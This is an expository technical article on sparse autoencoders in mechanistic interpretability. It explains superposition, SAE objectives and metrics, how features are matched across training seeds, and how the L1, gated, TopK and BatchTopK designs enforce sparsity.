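# How architecture, sparsity penalty and training data change which sparse autoencoder features appear

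## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of many directions, with only a few active at any moment. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a concept, such as Arabic script or a harmful request. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks carry out their computations. They are appealing because researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance.

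The directions together make up the SAE's dictionary, and two dictionaries for the same model can differ. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes two SAEs for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, identical in size and settings, one trained on chat conversations and the other on web text. Only the chat-trained SAE had a clean refusal latent, meaning a single hidden unit that fires at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. Whether the lack of such a latent in the other SAE is evidence that the model doesn't represent refusal depends on what an SAE is trained to optimize, and SAEs are not trained to find refusal or any other named concept.

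### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In some layers, each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron. Most neurons in language models respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

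The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in detail. If it is right, some mixing is unavoidable because there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents this as a pigeonhole argument. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore give each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions and add up the directions of the concepts present. Reading off one concept then picks up a little of the others, but this interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

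*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with two concepts stored in a single dimension. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the network store only the number $h = A - B$. The positive part of $h$ recovers $A$ and the positive part of $-h$ recovers $B$, unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each concept occurs independently on 1 percent of tokens, they cancel on one token in ten thousand, and this readout captures about 99 percent of the variance of each. A linear readout captures at most 50 percent, however rare the concepts are. Recovery therefore depends on both sparsity and a nonlinear step in the decoding.

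Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

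By their own account, it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that concepts might have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. If two concept directions are rotated 45 degrees from two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of four mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln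 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions even without superposition. SAEs are nevertheless built on the assumption that superposition, or something like it, holds, and that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $h$ for an activation with $d$ entries. The SAE first computes a vector $z$ with one entry for each of its $m$ latents, and then rebuilds the activation from $z$:

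$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is the pattern that one latent detects. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and leaves the rest positive; in the version of Bricken and colleagues it is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent writes into the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce, on average over many activations, the loss

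$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With an L1 penalty, $\Omega(z)$ is the sum of the latent activations. Other designs use $\sigma$ to limit the number of active latents and can omit the penalty.

The number of latents, $m$, is the width of the dictionary and is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. When $m$ is larger than $d$, the encoder has to infer a long vector from a short one, which generally has no unique solution. Sparsity makes this reasonable to attempt because it rules out most of the candidate solutions.

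Researchers usually report two measures of the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tokens. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The two measures pull against each other, since a larger allowance of active latents makes reconstruction easier, and an explained variance without its L0 is therefore hard to interpret.

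Width can also overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because some stop firing during training. These dead latents count toward $m$ but contribute nothing. The cutoff for calling a latent dead is a convention. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) call a latent dead after it has not fired for more than 20 consecutive training batches, or roughly 164,000 tokens in their setup. They revive dead latents with an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. Bricken and colleagues instead reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

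You can't tell from these numbers which concepts a dictionary contains. The two Qwen dictionaries, for example, had similar scores despite being trained on different kinds of text. Measured on the kind of text it was trained on, each explained about 81 percent of the variance, with an L0 of 57 for the chat-trained SAE and 63 for the other. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality but reported that they had not found one, and they relied partly on reading through the latents by hand.

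### Concept, latent and label

The word "feature" has caused confusion because researchers use it in different ways. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned toward the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down further. These definitions all describe something in the model, but people who work with SAEs also use the word for what comes out of the dictionary, and it is unclear whether the two coincide.

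It is safer to distinguish between concepts, features and labels. A concept is a property of the text or of the model's state that a person can name. A feature is what one latent has learned, as given by its decoder direction and the contexts in which it fires. A label is the description someone attaches to that latent.

Even in a favorable case, a latent may match its label only partly. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that they labeled "Arabic script". Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when it was strongly active. The latent did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent fired instead. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic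 characters, so the feature had some role in the computation. The label is fair, but the concept is spread over several latents, and anyone who equated it with this latent alone would wrongly infer that the model overlooks the Arabic "the".

Researchers rarely check labels this thoroughly because dictionaries are too large. More often, a language model writes the label and a separate test scores it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored each label in two dictionaries of 32,768 latents by how well it separated 100 passages on which the latent fired from 100 on which it did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A label about percent symbols marking proportions or rates scored 0.95.

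A high score shows only that the label predicts when the latent fires. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of the language model GPT-2 that had random weights and had not been trained, and the latents' labels could still score highly. Presumably the latents picked up regularities in the text that survive even random processing. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend testing the label on near misses as well as clear cases, and checking whether it also fits unrelated latents.

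The Qwen case has the opposite mismatch, a concept with no clean latent. Subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that tracks refusal, without any SAE. Removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less, so the model represents the concept, whatever either dictionary contains. Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction in their six levels of claim about a feature. The claim that some decoder can read a property from the activations is weaker than the claim that a method has recovered the property's own direction. The claim that the model uses that direction in its computation needs further evidence from interventions.

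### Why many dictionaries do equally well

The loss has no term for any particular concept. Training favors a latent when it reduces the average reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, so a dedicated refusal latent will appear only if it helps reconstruct the activations in the training text efficiently. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of a given structure is a separate endpoint.

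There can also be more than one economical solution. Suppose four latents lie in a plane, with directions at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and an activation of length 1 points at 45 degrees. Equal parts of the 0 and 90 degree latents reconstruct it exactly, and so do equal parts of the 30 and 60 degree latents. Each pair uses two latents, so a penalty that only counts active latents is the same for both. An L1 penalty favors the 30 and 60 degree pair because its latent activations add up to about 1.04, compared with 1.41 for the other pair. This preference doesn't depend on which pair corresponds to concepts that the model uses.

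In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) construct a dictionary and prove that, for every sufficiently accurate encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some share of the inputs. Two teams with identical dictionaries could therefore disagree about which latents are active. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, an SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the true directions in the limit where almost every activation contains a single concept and the directions do not reinforce one another. Language models are far from this limit, since their SAEs typically need dozens of active latents per token.

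In practice, the dictionary also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the SAE's random starting weights, because the loss has many local optima and the seed influences which one training reaches. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed, 30 percent of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can also differ in how repeatable their features are. Gerasimov and colleagues compared two SAE designs on GPT-2 that both explained 90.2 percent of the variance, with L0 values of 80 and 93. The share of features that almost never reappeared under other seeds was 11.8 percent in one design and 3.8 percent in the other.

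For the team without a refusal latent, this leaves several explanations open besides the model's lacking the concept. The latent may have lost out to an equally good description, or the training text may have offered too little reason to form it. Which explanation is likely depends on how the team built its SAE:

- The sparsity rule, whether an L1 penalty, a learned threshold or a fixed quota, settles which latents may fire on a given token.
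- The number of latents allowed to fire at once limits how many parts an activation can have.
- The width of the dictionary limits how many different features there is room for, and so how general or specific each one tends to be.
- The training text determines how often a concept comes up, and with that how much a latent for it would reduce the average error.
- The activations may come from a base model, which has only been through pre-training, or from the chat model made from it by further training to act as an assistant.
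- The seed is hardly a design choice, but it changes the features even when everything else stays the same.

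## How to tell whether two dictionaries contain the same feature

To measure how much these choices matter, researchers need a way to decide whether a feature in one dictionary also appears in another. The latents of an SAE have no particular order, so latent 12 in one run needn't correspond to latent 12 in the next. Shuffling the latents, while keeping each encoder row with its decoder column, rearranges the weights without changing the function the SAE computes. Researchers therefore pair up the latents first, then decide which pairs are similar enough to count as the same feature. They use several rules for this, which can give different results for the same two dictionaries.

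### Matching by direction

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Write $a_i$ for the directions in dictionary A and $b_j$ for those in dictionary B, all scaled to length 1. The simplest rule finds the nearest neighbor in B of each latent in A:

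$$s_i = \max_j \; a_i \cdot b_j.$$

A latent in dictionary A counts as shared if $s_i$, its maximum cosine similarity with any latent in dictionary B, reaches a threshold, often 0.7. This rule takes little compute, but it can match several latents in A to the same latent in B. If A has three nearly identical latents where B has one, all three count as shared, so the result can depend on which dictionary you start from.

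Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives every latent its own partner. For dictionaries of equal width, it finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}.$$

Because every latent must have a partner, some pairs have little in common, so the rule still needs a threshold. It can also miss feature splitting. If B divides one of A's features among three latents, only one of them can be its partner. In practice the two rules mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 seeds and found that the sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 percent.

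Both rules, as described, compare only decoder vectors, which determine what a latent writes. Paulo and Belrose therefore computed a second Hungarian matching from the encoder rows, which determine what a latent detects. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The average cosine was 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this stricter count alongside the maximum cosine, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also checks whether the two matchings agree. The check is still incomplete because a latent's firing also depends on its bias and, in some designs, on how strongly other latents respond.

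An example in two dimensions shows how much can depend on the threshold. Let dictionary A have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let B be A rotated by 37 degrees, which gives approximately $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The cosines, with A's directions as rows and B's as columns, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pairing each direction with its rotated copy gives a total cosine similarity of 1.6, and the other pairing gives 0, so both matching rules choose the first. At a threshold of 0.7 both features count as shared, and at 0.9 neither does. But the two dictionaries span the same plane. An activation of length 1 at 60 degrees is $0.50\,a_1 + 0.87\,a_2$ in A and $0.92\,b_1 + 0.39\,b_2$ in B. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly with two latents, but the first latent is the weaker one in A and the stronger one in B. A rule that compares directions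 one at a time doesn't detect the shared plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features that don't reappear individually when training uses other seeds lie in subspaces that do reappear.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes a cosine of 0.7 much less likely to occur by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and projecting one direction onto the other captures only 49 percent of its squared length.

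Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoid a threshold by using the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which let only the $k$ most strongly activated latents fire on each token. The rotated dictionaries above would also score 0.80, as would two dictionaries with four fifths of their directions identical and the rest perpendicular, so the average doesn't measure the share of features in common. Taking the absolute value also counts opposite directions as a perfect match, even though two such latents push the reconstruction in opposite ways because their activations are never negative.

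### Matching by firing pattern or by effect

Two latents can also count as the same feature if they fire on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this with

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}},$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the activations of a latent in each SAE. The value is 0 if they never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. They prove that this measure and the decoder cosine can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Suppose that one latent fires on a word in legal texts, another fires on it in medical texts, and both write the same direction. Their decoder cosine is 1 and $\rho$ is 0. Conversely, two latents that always fire together may write perpendicular directions, which gives a cosine of 0 and a $\rho$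 of 1.

Feature splitting lowers $\rho$. If several latents in B divide the contexts of one latent in A, without overlap and with the same activations, then $\rho$ between each of them and the original latent is the square root of its share of the original's squared activation. An even split in two gives 0.71 and an even split in three gives 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore accept the two-way split and reject the three-way one, even though they differ only in the number of latents.

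Firing patterns also depend on the text used for the comparison. If neither latent fires on that text, the measure is undefined. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories, and compared them on stories about animals and about family. Their overall measure of difference between dictionaries was 2.6 percent higher on the family stories for the same SAEs. They also used partial matches instead of yes-or-no ones. Each latent gets a weight based on its mean squared activation, and an optimization distributes that weight over similar latents in the other dictionary. In one comparison, two latents both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99 percent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second latent's weight, a difference that a one-to-one match would hide.

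Neither direction nor firing pattern shows what the model does with a latent's contribution. To test that, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed matched latents from two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test subtracts one latent's contribution from every token at a layer, runs the remaining layers and records the change $\delta$ in the output. It then does the same for the latent's Hungarian partner from another seed, which gives a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

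$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of held-out images. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary width, 12, 41 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed. None did when Li shuffled the partners.

In these tests a cosine above 0.7 was necessary but not sufficient. No pair passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7, but in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer helps explain why. If $c$ is the decoder cosine and $r$ is the ratio of the two latents' overall activation strengths, the relative error is

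$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

The best possible ratio is $r = c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$. To pass at a limit of 0.25, a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87. The rotated latents in the example would fail even if they always fired together, because their error would be at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Later layers can change the error, but Li found that applying the same limit at the edited layer correctly predicted the output result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

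Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the single partner with a fitted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favorable setting. Comparing effects can make two different directions look like the same feature, because later layers may respond to both in the same way. It also takes a lot of compute, since it requires a separate run of those layers for every latent. The pass rates may not hold for language models. Li used L1 penalties, and in the setting with the lowest rate an average of 552 latents fired per token, far more than in most of the language-model SAEs discussed so far.

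### How much changes with the seed alone

Paulo and Belrose applied their strict rule to SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42 percent of features were shared between two seeds, and replacing Hungarian matching with maximum cosine hardly changed this figure. The cosines formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most pairs were either clear matches or clear mismatches, unlike the rotated pair in the example.

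They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine. About 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 58 percent chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1 percent would go unmatched in all eight, so some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline best. Some latents may therefore have no counterpart however many SAEs are trained, although nine runs are too few to extrapolate from with confidence.

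The same matching rule produced the 30 percent figure for the Llama 3 8B SAE with 131,000 latents. The model, training text and dictionary width all differ from the Pythia experiment, so the lower figure can't be attributed to any one of them. But on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time and found that more latents or a larger $k$ reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it.

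Firing frequency partly explains which latents reappear. The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often tended to have none. However, a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the latents that reappeared everywhere. Song and colleagues found a more regular trend in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times per million. These lowest and highest frequency groups contained only 127 and 33 latents, but similarity also rose with frequency across the groups in between. A latent for a rare concept is therefore less likely to reappear, even when the model and training text stay the same.

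Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One latent in the first Pythia SAE had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and latents found under more seeds had better labels on average. But a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored highly, so a single training run misses some interpretable features.

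How much the seed matters also depends on the architecture. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, than for TopK SAEs. (A gated SAE decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.) ReLU SAEs still overlapped more than TopK SAEs when they controlled for sparsity. On Pythia-160M, however, Song and colleagues ranked TopK and a close variant of it highest.

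The two rankings come from different models and different measures. Song and colleagues also tuned each architecture for consistency before comparing them. Their measure averages over every latent, and their ReLU SAE had a larger proportion of latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered its average. Neither ranking shows which architecture is more reproducible in general, and a claim that one is more reproducible is incomplete without the measure and settings.

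### The seed as a baseline

If two seeds share only 42 percent of their features, a large difference between two dictionaries is no evidence that a design choice caused it. Suppose a team trains one SAE on chat conversations and another on web text, and finds that they share 40 percent of their features. That sounds like a strong effect of the training text. But if two seeds on the same text share 42 percent, there is almost nothing left for the text to explain. The quantity of interest is

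$$\Delta = \bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{different}},$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{same}}$ is the average share of features in common between seeds trained under identical conditions, and $\bar{S}_{\text{different}}$ is the average between SAEs trained under different conditions. The comparison between two architectures or corpora means something only if $\Delta$ is clearly larger than the variation from one pair of seeds to another. Both averages also need the same matching rule and threshold, and the same dictionary width and training length, since these change the overlap by themselves.

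If a refusal latent appears in an SAE trained on chat but not in one trained on web text, either the training data or the random seed could be responsible. Training five SAEs on each dataset, each with a different seed, could give much stronger evidence. Suppose the latent appears in all five SAEs trained on chat and in none of the five trained on web text. If the training data made no difference and exactly five of the ten SAEs had the latent, the probability that they would be the five trained on chat is 1 in 252.

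Reusing a seed can give two SAEs the same starting weights, which may make them more alike than independent ones would be. That similarity can be mistaken for evidence about the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to the close matches other researchers found between SAEs on neighboring layers.

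Two seeds per condition can reveal variation between seeds but may be too few to measure it. In the comparison of animal and family stories, Suvorikova and colleagues estimated that the choice of five seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents, with standard errors of 0.0038 and 0.0018. The difference between the topics was 0.026, much larger than either standard error. When they repeated the analysis with ten seeds on each of three larger models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero.

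### Why a plausible label is not enough

Comparing labels is not a substitute for matching latents, because a good label on one latent doesn't show that another seed would produce a counterpart, as the Supreme Court example illustrates. Once latents have been matched, those with more similar directions do have more similar labels on average. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched latents' labels on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines and 8.3 for those with cosines above 0.58.

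A latent can get a good label even if the language model is untrained, as the random version of GPT-2 showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model label them. The same language model then used each label to judge whether the latent really fired on the marked tokens in a set of passages. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights across layers.

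Heap and colleagues used a control to check that their scoring test could produce low scores. They kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance. In the randomized models, by contrast, a word always starts from the same vector, and random layers can preserve enough of that regularity for an SAE to find it. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to label correctly, even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

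In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which fits the idea that they respond to more abstract properties. In the randomized models, latents at every depth fired on only one or a few tokens. Label scores for trained and randomized models also differed more at the smallest model sizes. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can fail to reveal whatever more an SAE learns from a trained model.

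Their experiment didn't test whether the same features reappear under other seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. A large share of the features reappeared in nearly every run when GPT-2 had its trained weights, but that share was much smaller when its weights were random, across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

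## How L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders decide which features are active

When two dictionaries differ by more than their seeds can explain, one possible reason is that their SAEs enforce sparsity in different ways. All the common designs start from the same quantity. For each latent $i$, the encoder computes a pre-activation

$$p_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $b_i$ its offset. A high $p_i$ suggests that the latent's pattern is present. Because encoder rows overlap, however, $p_i$ is often somewhat above zero when the pattern is absent, so the SAE needs a rule for which pre-activations to ignore.

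That rule has to be learnable by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. The number of active latents is hard to reduce this way because it stays constant under most small changes and then jumps by one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designs differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

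The L1 design, which Bricken and colleagues used, replaces the count with a sum that changes smoothly:

$$z_i = \max(0, p_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

If a latent reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the L1 penalty, training pushes its pre-activation to zero or below, and the ReLU switches it off. Training could also halve the penalty without increasing sparsity, by halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder column. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues kept every decoder column at length 1. A later variant instead multiplies each latent activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

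The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that the activation is $a$ times a direction of length 1, and that a single latent with exactly this decoder direction fires with strength $f$. The loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value would be negative, so the best permitted choice is zero:

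$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent fires at 0.5, even though firing at 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. The L1 penalty lowers every active latent by $\lambda/2$, so weaker latents lose a larger fraction of their value.

A ReLU can distort feature strengths even without the penalty. Suppose a latent's pre-activation reaches 0.2 when its concept is absent. The SAE can remove these false activations by lowering $b_i$ by 0.2, but this also subtracts 0.2 from every correct value. Larger encoder weights could restore one of those values, but not all of them at once.

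### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced shrinkage to the encoder's having two jobs, detecting which latents are active and estimating how strongly. Sparsity requires a penalty only on detection. They therefore gave each latent a gate and a separate estimate of its magnitude:

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot (h - b_{dec}) + b_i^{gate}, \qquad z_i = \mathbb{1}[\pi_i > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (h - b_{dec}) + b_i^{mag}\right).$$

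The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\pi_i > 0]$ is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. Both paths use the same encoder direction $w_i$ and differ only in scale and offset, so with this weight tying the second path adds just two parameters per latent. In tests of gated autoencoders, separate encoder directions for the two paths gave slightly worse results despite the greater freedom.

The gate is a step function, so no gradient passes through it. Training gets around this with a loss of three terms:

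$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert h - \hat{h}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The reconstruction error trains the magnitudes and the decoder, and the L1 penalty pushes gates closed. The auxiliary term at the end keeps useful gates open by penalizing error when the positive gate values are used as latent activations to reconstruct $h$. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't affect the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term train the decoder, performance fell. Running the decoder twice adds about 50 percent to the compute for each training step.

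For a single latent considered alone, minimizing a gated SAE's sparsity penalty and auxiliary term is the same calculation as for an L1 SAE. The best gate value is $a - \lambda/2$, so the gate opens when $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can return $a$ itself. In this idealized case, a gated SAE has the same cutoff as an L1 SAE but no shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs with the ratio

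$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{h} \cdot h]},$$

which is 1 when reconstructions have the right scale and lower when they are too small. On a one-layer language model, gated SAEs had a ratio of about 1. L1 SAEs fell below 1, and fell further as $\lambda$ increased.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether gated and L1 SAEs differ only in shrinkage, in which case both could contain the same features at different strengths. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap, so they concluded that gated training had learned better encoder and decoder directions. The experiment doesn't separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's. Some of the gap could also come from the many latents that L1 SAEs leave weakly active, which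 raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much. The researchers acknowledge that pruning these after training might help.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this older idea to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Their encoder and main loss are

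$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{enc}(h - b_{dec})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2.$$

TopK in effect applies a threshold that varies by token so that exactly $k$ latents pass. Setting $k$ fixes L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty researchers have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach the L0 they want.

The main loss trains only the latents that make the top $k$, so a latent that never does gets no gradient and stays dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in some of their runs. They used two remedies. One was to start each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. The other was an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

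1. Flag a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for some number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error that the active latents leave, $e = h - \hat{h}$.
3. Reconstruct that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to get $\hat{e}$.
4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ to the loss.

With both remedies, only 7 percent of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

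Gao and colleagues also checked for shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the strengths rose on average, as you would expect if L1 had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. Reconstruction improved in both, but the gap between them narrowed without closing, so the designs must also differ in which latents they activate, their decoder directions, or both.

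Gao and colleagues acknowledge that giving every token exactly $k$ latents is probably wasteful, because some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch of $n$ tokens, keeping the $nk$ largest latent activations wherever they occur. With the paper's batches of 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, this is 131,072 activations per batch. One of the trained SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It used few on the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information.

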